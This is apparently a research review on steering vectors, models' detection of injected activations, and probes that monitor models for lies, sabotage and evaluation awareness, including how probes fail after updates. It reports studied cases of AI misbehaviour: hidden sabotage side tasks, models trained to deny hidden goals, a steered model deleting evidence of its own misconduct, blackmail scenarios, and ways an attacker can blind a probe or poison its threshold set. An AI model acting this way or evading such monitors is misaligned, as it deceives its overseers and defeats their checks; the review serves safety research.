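Finding out whether a model detects a vector requires a different test, in which the model has to report the change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced one in 2025. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injected vector for "bread" was the activation at the end of "Tell me about bread" minus the average for unrelated words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named about 20% of the concepts, and almost never reported a thought when none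 had been injected.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on open models. The chat version of Gemma 3 27B detected an average of 38% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false alarms. Its detection rate for individual concepts ranged from 0% for mirrors to 100% for garlic.

Gemma's base version reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so its answers did not indicate when a thought had been injected. Because a base model may not treat the question as one to answer truthfully, the test can show that its reports are unreliable, but not that its activations lack information about the injection.

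Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B at each stage of post-training to find where the ability to notice steering comes from. They also did short training runs of their own on 5,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, in percentage points, so a model that cannot tell steered from unsteered trials scores 0.

| Model | Detection minus false alarms |
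|---|---|
| Developer's SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Developer's DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO | +14.4 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with better and worse answers shuffled | +0.6 |
| SFT checkpoint, then DPO with better and worse answers swapped | −21.8 |
| SFT checkpoint, then more SFT on the better answers | −13.5 |
| Base model, then DPO without SFT | +8.4 |

DPO can therefore elicit detection, while standard SFT does not, even with the same good answers. The comparison between better and worse answers seems to matter much more than the subject, since leaving out any one domain, such as mathematics or safety, still produced detection. These experiments are better controlled than the comparisons of released checkpoints for refusal, because several runs differ only in the objective or the labels.

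This is still a modest effect in one model. When the researchers applied DPO to Gemma's base version, the score reached only +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's chat version. Gemma's full post-training must add something that the researchers' short runs did not.

### How a changed activation becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers:

1. The researchers add a concept vector at layer 37.
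2. In the layers just after that, many features become more active as the vector gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers. Some are specific to a concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to general things such as interjections.
3. In layers 45 to 61, other features, called gates, push the model towards answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection.
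4. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

A toy version shows why this differs from a vector that simply promotes "Yes". Let x be the size of the push along some direction, and suppose that one carrier responds to positive pushes and another to negative ones:

gate = max(0, 3 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))

With no push, the gate is 3 and the model answers "No". A push of either 4 or −4 lowers the gate to 0, so the model can report a change in both cases. In Gemma, for 23% of pairs of well-detected concepts, the model detected the difference vector between the two concepts and also its reverse. A single "Yes" direction would not explain detection in these pairs, because reversing the vector would then reverse its effect.

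Interventions support the idea that the gates affect detection. When the researchers returned the top 200 gate features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the features' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25% of trials. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. That gate responded much less to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training develops the mechanism.

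Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found something similar in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They asked the models which of ten words had a vector added to it, with "none" as a possible answer. Restoring a group of 32 attention heads to their normal outputs made the models answer "none" more often, even when other heads still carried information about the vector's location.

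Post-training also hides some of what a model can detect. When Macar and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Gemma, detection at a lower steering strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of control trials. They suggest that refusal training teaches the model to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was asked whether it detected an injection made earlier in the conversation, and it gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. The logit lens showed a clear signal around layer 60 of 64, but the signal faded before the output. A document explaining how a model might detect such changes raised the probability to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% without an injection.

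A low detection rate may therefore be due to the prompt as much as to the model. The same document raised accuracy further in Qwen2.5-72B, to 89%, but lowered it from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B.

### Does detection improve with size?

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) provide the most direct comparison of model sizes in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They first showed that yes-or-no questions can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, injections made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the model was asked about an injected thought or about the moon being made of green cheese. They therefore asked models which of several sentences had received the vector, so that a bias toward "yes" could not help them answer correctly.

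With five sentences, where chance is 20%, and the best layer and strength for each model, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters was correct in at most 20% of cases, the 3-billion model in about 65% and the 8-billion model in about 88%. With ten sentences, where chance is 10%, and an average over all layers and strengths, they scored only 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.8%. Larger models may have a clearer advantage at their best settings than across the range a developer might use.

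Training mattered more than size. After fine-tuning on this task, the 1B model's average rose to 60.6%, while the 8B model reached only 28.3%.

### Sensing a change without knowing its content

A model that detects an injection often cannot identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% of trials. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could read the content of the injected vector, their wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept.

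Two further tests distinguish detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often if the vector had been added in a middle or late layer. The right concept also appeared later in its answers than wrong guesses, after about 43 words instead of 12 in one setting. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a change and then guesses the concept, and that continued steering sometimes pushes it towards the right word.

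Other evidence suggests that some information about the steered concept remains after steering stops. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose from nine concepts once the steering had ended. Under the most favorable prompt, a late layer pointed to "programming" in 99.9% of cases and "death" in 89%, but never to "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that earlier steering can make a concept more likely without the model recognizing where it came from.

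Models that seem to detect steering may be reacting to anything unusual, including a strange prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when given a separate answer for text manipulation, they could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

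Zou and colleagues respond that detecting an unusual internal state can still count as introspection if the report depends on that state. They kept the text identical across trials, so the prompt could not reveal the answer. For steering, whether this counts as introspection matters less than whether the model can tell an added vector from an odd prompt. If it detects both in the same way, it has little basis for deciding what to undo.

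Models may also act on a change that they don't report. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove the steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% under random vectors and 4 to 5% under positive steering. Sometimes it used the tool while writing that it had no personal experiences. The negative vector may itself have caused the tool use, since steering a model towards distress could make it try to escape. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) similarly reports that injected pain states changed behavior and remained readable, but raised reports of pain by at most 2.2 percentage points over controls.

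### Models trained to detect steering became easier to steer

If detection leads to resistance, a model trained to detect steering should be harder to steer. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The training data included trials with concept vectors, random vectors or no injection, plus ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities.

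On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. Before training, it detected 7.9%. The researchers then steered five of the models towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions. The table shows how often they gave the intended wrong answer, averaged over six strengths.

| Model | Injections detected after training | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
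|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, so they gave neither the right answer nor the intended wrong one. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer. Training seems to have widened the usable window, the range of strengths that steer a model without making it incoherent.

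Damage from fine-tuning may be another reason. Gemma's accuracy on a set of school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%. Fine-tuning the same models on an unrelated task would help show how much of the change comes from learning to detect vectors.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also argue that the models use separate pathways to detect a vector and to produce an answer. In Gemma 2 9B, later layers gradually turned the changes caused by different concepts towards one shared direction, which the model used to report that it had detected a vector. This process does not remove the vector's effect on the answer.

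The trained detector is also easy to evade. It caught at least 64% of steering vectors whose cosine similarity to the kind used in training was about 0.7 or higher, but fewer than 10% of those with a similarity below 0.3. A vector built by another method could therefore go unnoticed.

### Would stronger models shrug off steering?

The evidence that models notice steering and recover from it is weak. The clearest case is a 70B model that recovered in 3.8% of answers, partly because it could detect that its text was off topic. Larger models may detect injections better, but results from the fine-tuned models show that detection can improve while resistance to steering gets worse.

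Recovery may be even rarer when researchers steer behavioral traits, because a slightly more flattering or cautious answer still addresses the question, while a passage about body positions is out of place in an answer about probability. McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract features because models struggle to recognize that kind of steering as abnormal. The team has not tested recovery from steering towards honesty or against evaluation awareness.

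Future models could still become more resistant, especially if developers train them to answer correctly while a steering vector is active. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this kind of training, as do Fonseca Rivera and Africa. It could protect a model whose activations an attacker can change, but it could also stop a developer from steering the model towards honesty.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from harmful steering. Identifying the concept, even perfectly, would not reveal who added the vector or why. For example, a vector that reduces refusal could come from an attacker seeking dangerous instructions or from a developer correcting a model that refuses safe requests.

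## Can a probe still monitor a model after more training or at a larger size?

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them, so it could monitor a model that resists steering. A team can train a new probe for each model or keep using an old one as the model changes, but there is much stronger evidence that new probes work.

### New probes for lies and sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine open models: five sizes of Qwen3.5 from 2 to 397 billion parameters, three sizes of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. In half of their dataset's 163,016 conversations, the assistant's last reply contains a falsehood that the model should recognize, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

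The four kinds of probe compared all read the same six layers. The simplest averages the scores of six linear probes, one per layer, and another replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The other two, EFC and axial, read many tokens and all six layers together. On the largest Qwen model, the axial probe has 7.3 million parameters and the linear one about 25,000.

The main test was detecting sabotage. The models worked as agents on tasks from two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, and in some runs the researchers also prompted them to complete a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?". They filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two.

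The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate on the largest Qwen model, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. The researchers set every threshold on the test data, so these detection rates may not hold in deployment.

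The choice of probe mattered less than the size of the model. In each family, all four probes did much worse on the smallest model. On each larger model, the probes' AUROCs differed by at most 0.05, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89, the small neural networks 0.94, and EFC and axial 0.98. The follow-up question may account for part of the trend with model size, because changing its wording moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2B model but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models of 9B or larger.

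The follow-up question also lets us compare the probes with the model's own report, measured by how much more probability the model gives to admitting the lie than to denying it. The best probes beat this measure on sabotage, but they had no clear advantage on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B trained to deny a hidden goal. On those, the median AUROC was 0.913 for the model's own report and 0.908 for the axial probe.

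One of these eight models had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied this goal to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free-tier customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. A probe may therefore miss a goal that isn't active in the current conversation.

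Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Did you lie?*, which tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But for the three that use activations or answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 on models trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance.

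Seven of the eight hidden-goal models in the later study come from this earlier one. Hollinsworth and colleagues had more training data and larger probes, which may explain their better results. They also used AUROC, which is more forgiving than balanced accuracy because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

### How probe error falls with size

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the effect of size more systematically, on 20 base models and six tasks. With a million labeled examples of true and false statements, a probe's error on Qwen2.5 followed

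1 − AUROC = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives an error of 0.098 at 7B and 0.059 at 70B. Other families had steeper or shallower curves. Unlike the proposed power law for evaluation awareness, this one comes with a test on larger models. Laws fitted on a family's smaller models predicted the error of the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

The probe also needed fewer labeled examples on larger models. To get halfway from chance to its best score, it needed about 8,200 on the 0.5B model and 240 on the 72B model. But all of these probes read text that the researchers supplied. In the sycophancy task, for example, an assistant agreed with a claim, and the probe had to tell whether the claim was false. This is closer to detecting falsehood than a tendency to flatter.

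### A good probe can be a weak steering vector

A team that already has a steering vector for a trait might be tempted to use it as a probe. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same direction suits both jobs in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews, and compared a range of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, I is the identity matrix, and Σ measures how much activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, w is the difference in means. A smaller λ gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within a class, because that variation makes the scores noisy.

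Suppose the difference in means is (3, 4), and the two coordinates have variances of 1 and 16 within each class. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (3/1, 4/16) = (3, 0.25). If the scores are normally distributed, this direction has an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the difference in means. But a push along it moves the activation only 66% as far towards the other class's average as an equal push along the difference in means.

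The real models showed the same pattern. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. At equal side effects, the best truthfulness probe changed the model's answers 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means. The best sentiment probe, however, steered about as well as the difference in means.

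Probes also transferred between the three models better than steering vectors did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair of models on neutral text and used it to move directions from one model to the other. The probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC, while steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 comparisons, although losses look small when AUROC is near its ceiling.

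### Does the model use the steering direction by itself?

Steering shows that a direction can change behavior, but the unsteered model may produce that behavior in another way. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) tested this possibility for refusal and sycophancy in the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B.

For refusal, they disabled the 3,000 connections between model components that contributed most to the refusal direction at layer 15. The log-odds of refusing harmful requests fell from 4.9 to −9.7. When they then restored only the activation's component along the refusal direction, the log-odds rose to 4.1. This recovered 94% of the drop, so nearly all of the lost signal had passed through that direction.

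Sycophancy was different. Steering cut the sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100. To see how much of the natural behavior uses the steering vector's direction, the researchers ran the model once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with the opposite instruction, then copied parts of the second run's activations into the first. Copying only the component along the steering vector removed 30% of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers. Copying everything except that component removed 49%, and copying the whole activation removed 81%.

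A monitor built from this sycophancy vector could therefore miss sycophancy that arises through the rest of the activation. The study did not test such a monitor, so it may still work, but a good steering vector isn't necessarily a good probe. A team can train a separate probe on the examples used to build the vector, then test it on sycophancy that occurs without steering.

Another risk of using one vector for both monitoring and steering is that steering against it lowers the probe's score by construction, so the monitor would show an improvement even if the model remained just as sycophantic.

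### Four ways an old probe can fail

Even a good probe may stop working when a team retrains the model or replaces it with a larger one:

- The trait's direction can rotate. Tsatsos found that moderate rotations did little harm to probes for harmful requests, but a larger rotation could.
- The best layer can change, as it did for evaluation awareness in larger Qwen and Gemma models. A probe fixed at the old layer may then read a weaker signal.
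- A trait can split into several. After post-training, sycophantic lies were less aligned with other falsehoods, so ordinary truth probes missed more of them.
- The baseline can shift, so that all scores rise or fall while the threshold stays where it was.

A baseline shift is easy to miss because it can leave AUROC unchanged. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful prompts follow the same curve centered on 2.5. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if retraining moves every score by one standard deviation.

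| Change in all scores | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Up by 1 | 9% | 88% | 0.96 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 20% | 0.96 |

With a million harmless prompts a day, the upward shift would raise false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000. The downward shift is more dangerous because nobody complains about missing alarms. False alarms would also rise, to 6% of harmless prompts, if the harmless scores kept the same mean but their spread grew by half.

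### Thresholds after real updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained a linear probe to detect harmful prompts on one released model, set its threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate, and applied both unchanged to the model's successor. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows some of the results.

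| Update | False alarms multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
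| Tülu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. In the last row, the probe lost half of its detections, although its AUROC barely changed. Shifting and stretching the old scores to match the mean and spread of the new ones reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of cases, compared with 73% for shifting alone.

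The move from a base model to its first post-trained version looks riskier for a probe than the later stages. Part of the jump in OLMo 2 may come from the prompts, because the researchers gave the base model raw text and the SFT model a chat format. But the probes' directions also suggest this pattern. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.998 between the evaluation-awareness probes for OLMo's SFT, DPO and final reasoning models, but only 0.72 to 0.83 between those and the base model's probe. The Mistral chat update is a reason to check probes on later releases too.

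Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that a probe's ranking can also get worse. Duan trained probes on two chat models, then fine-tuned the models or compressed them by storing their weights at lower precision. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in at most 3.3% after compression. New probes trained on a sample of the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still in the updated models.

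The two studies may disagree about AUROC because they built their probes differently. Shire and Kim averaged activations over many tokens, trained on 3,200 prompts and chose the best layer. Duan read only the last token, trained on at most 700 examples and included results from six layers, some of which may have been poorly suited to probing.

### Carrying a probe to a larger model

A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on a larger one, because its weights refer to the original model's coordinates. The same problem arises between models of equal width. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance.

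An alternative method describes each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example texts. These angles mean roughly the same thing in both models, so a probe trained on them in one model can be used on the other without new labels. On multiple-choice questions, a probe for the correct answer trained on a 1B Llama model reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70B Llama model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model.

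Safety probes lost more performance when transferred. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes for unsafe replies between models, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.95 for probes trained on the target model. A transferred probe for correct mathematics scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on that model. A team could use a transferred probe while it collects labels, but it would still need some labeled examples to check whether the probe works.

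### What to check after each training stage

These results suggest four checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model in the format used in deployment, and count the false alarms. With 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the count will typically be between 7 and 13, so several thousand prompts are better.
2. Reset the threshold on those prompts. In nine of Shire and Kim's comparisons, this brought false alarms back to within 2% of their target.
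3. Measure detection at the new threshold on labeled examples, separately for each kind of harm or lie.
4. Train a new probe at every layer and compare it with the old one. A large gap means that the direction, the best layer or the trait itself has changed.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim added 10 high-scoring harmful prompts to a set of 1,000 harmless ones, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold. They also showed that an attacker who controlled the training update could hide one category of harm from the probe without changing its AUROC or false-alarm rate enough to raise suspicion. Labeled examples from that category exposed the attack, so each category needs its own test.

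The code that sets the threshold is also worth testing. Cooney and colleagues found an error in this code in an earlier study of deception probes. The study had reported that probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms, but the corrected figure was 73%.

Duan suggests mapping the new activations back to the old model's coordinates. This needs no labels, and it repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that required it. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, the false-alarm rate often remained far from its target, so the probe still needs a new threshold after the mapping.

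### Which traits are safest to monitor with an old probe?

Old probes seem most reliable for detecting whether simple statements are true. Du and colleagues found that probes trained on base models worked about as well on chat models as new probes did. Old probes seem next most reliable for detecting harmful requests, which they often still score higher than harmless ones, though their thresholds can be far off.

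In Duan's tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 8% of cases for probes that separate dangerous requests from safe ones with similar wording, 36% for probes that detect harmful prompts in general, and 57% for probes that detect personal information. These probes all read properties of the prompt, so the ranking may not carry over to probes for behavioral traits.

An old truth probe is a poor choice for detecting sycophantic lying. For evaluation awareness, a probe trained at the SFT stage may keep working through later training, at least in OLMo, but one trained on the base model needs replacing or careful testing. There is little evidence on whether old probes still detect sabotage or deliberate deception, because Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for each model family and size.

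## Does steering work as a safety tool on frontier models?

The developers of the most capable closed models don't publish weights or parameter counts, so outsiders can't steer these models or compare their sizes. Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. Anthropic describes steering experiments in several of its system cards, mainly to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

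### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. On prompts that tempt the model to misbehave, the ten features whose activity rose most included several for fake or fictional content. One of these responded to false statements and promoted words such as "fraud" and "suspicious". The activity of these features hardly changed on ordinary pre-training documents.

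The final model also made more mentions of being tested than the early one did, and those mentions alone could have activated these features. To avoid this problem on the main set of prompts, the researchers read the features before the model wrote anything.

They then steered against evaluation awareness with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, including four whose activity had grown during training. The remaining four vectors were differences between activations for paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The table compares the final model's behavior with that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

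| Test | Mentions of being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the first test, all 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but only some led to misaligned actions. Ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, had less effect on these mentions and caused no misaligned actions.

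Ten random vectors are a small control group for 14 chosen ones. If three of the 24 vectors had caused misaligned actions, and chosen vectors were no more likely to do so than random ones, all three would be among the chosen 14 about 18% of the time. With five such vectors, the chance drops to 5%. Anthropic also didn't scale the sentence-pair vectors to the same length, so some may have worked better just because they were longer.

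In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct without leaving a log. When it was not steered, it refused and did not mention a possible test. When the researchers steered against a vector for being tested, it deleted the evidence. This suggests that an unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not discuss whether it should delete the evidence, which was unusual for misaligned answers in this scenario. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning.

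Reading the same features gave weaker results. On an earlier checkpoint, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 prompts. Among answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features predicted misaligned behavior only slightly better than chance. Steering these features can therefore change behavior even though they explain little of how it varies without steering.

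The earlier checkpoint was also easier to steer into misaligned actions, sometimes misbehaving more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in other ways. The earlier checkpoint already misbehaved occasionally, so steering of the same strength may have been enough to change more of its answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that post-training weakened the vectors.

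### What the test found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic repeated this kind of test on Claude Opus 4.5 and then on Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026) describes four vectors for evaluation awareness, each built from contrasting prompts. The controls came from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

The researchers steered with a dose of 0.1, meaning that each vector was a tenth as long as the average activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the strongest dose that kept garbled answers rare. The OLMo-3 study used higher doses, 0.3 to 0.5, but here the researchers built a vector for every layer. If ten vectors of this length point in the same direction, their sum is as long as the average activation.

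Only one of the four vectors had a clear effect. It contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one having a conversation. In automated audits, where another model plays out varied scenarios, Opus 4.6 less often mentioned being tested when steered against this vector, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately. The steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from cooperating with harmful user requests or harmful system prompts.

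Misaligned behavior stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, deceiving users and sycophancy. The researchers also tested for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) on two sets of biology questions. Steering against evaluation awareness or refusal did not significantly change the scores.

The increase in cooperation with misuse has two plausible explanations. Opus 4.6 may behave better when it detects a possible test, in which case the audits underestimate how often it would help with misuse in ordinary use. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. Steering would then remove a defense that also works in ordinary use, and the steered model would behave worse than the one people use.

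The results near zero are also inconclusive, because the model may still have recognized the tests. In the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked for unspoken awareness with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and found that it fell substantially but stayed fairly high.

That measure probably overstates unspoken awareness. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and counted the answer as showing awareness if the oracle's description of any one token suggested it. If the oracle wrongly suggested awareness on 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of answers from a model with no awareness. The fall in the measure after steering is more informative than its absolute level.

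These tests are becoming more important. In the summary of its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that mentions of being tested are significantly more common in this model's outputs than in those of earlier models. It also seems largely possible to tell tests from real use by the model's activations, although the effects on behavior have been modest so far.

Testers need access to a model's activations to try steering it. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from the Opus 4.6 card about early tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs referred so often to being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Ivanov guesses that Apollo had no access to the model's internals.

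### A vector from before the behavior existed

Nobody knows for certain how Claude would act if it were sure a situation was real, so Anthropic can't check whether steering reproduces that behavior. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a known difference into a model, which learned to add type hints (labels for the kind of data each variable holds) to Python code during tests but not in ordinary use.

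The researchers first continued pre-training on documents that described the model as behaving this way, then trained the model to do so. They meant this to imitate how such a habit might arise naturally. Type hints are harmless and make the result easy to check, because a model that classifies its setting as deployment should leave them out.

The steering vector came from the original model, before either training step. It still suppressed evaluation awareness in the trained model, which then acted during tests as if it were deployed.

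It matters when in training a vector was built, because one from the final model may be unreliable. Suppose training teaches a model to behave well whenever it detects a test. A vector built from that model could combine "this is a test" with "behave well", and subtracting it would suppress both. The model might then misbehave because "behave well" was suppressed, even if it still recognized the test. A vector built before that training can't contain this association because the model hadn't learned it yet.

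The experiment also suggests that directions can survive further training. The original model already had a direction that represented being tested, and the new habit depended on it enough that the original model's vector could switch the habit off. The backtracking direction in Llama is similar, since fine-tuning also attached a new response to an existing direction.

But this extra training was much narrower than full post-training. Since the direction for evaluation awareness in OLMo barely changed after SFT, a vector from an early chat checkpoint may be safer than one from the base model. A developer could save a vector at the SFT stage, before any reinforcement learning that might reward gaming tests, and compare its effects with those of a vector from the final model.

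### When a bookshelf changes the blackmail rate

A steering vector can also change behavior without changing the trait it is named for. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's experiment on GLM-5, a large model with public weights. Their test gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. The details below come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

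The team built one of its control vectors from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. It changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. GLM-5 typically resorted to blackmail when the researchers steered it towards the bottom shelf, but when they steered it towards the top shelf, it often wrote that it was in a test and did not blackmail anyone.

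The effects were also irregular. Increasing a vector's strength could reverse the change in behavior. In some cases, a vector made GLM-5 less likely to mention being tested and also less likely to misbehave when it didn't mention a test. Misbehavior should not have become rarer in those cases if steering only removed the model's awareness of being tested.

One possible explanation is that GLM-5 is near the threshold between treating the scenario as a test and treating it as real, so many unrelated vectors can move it to either side. Even the bookshelf vector, which has nothing to do with testing, would then change behavior by changing the model's awareness of being tested. Alternatively, the vectors may directly affect the tendency to blackmail, with the mentions of testing as a side effect. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of awareness that doesn't depend on what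 the model writes, such as a probe trained on other prompts.

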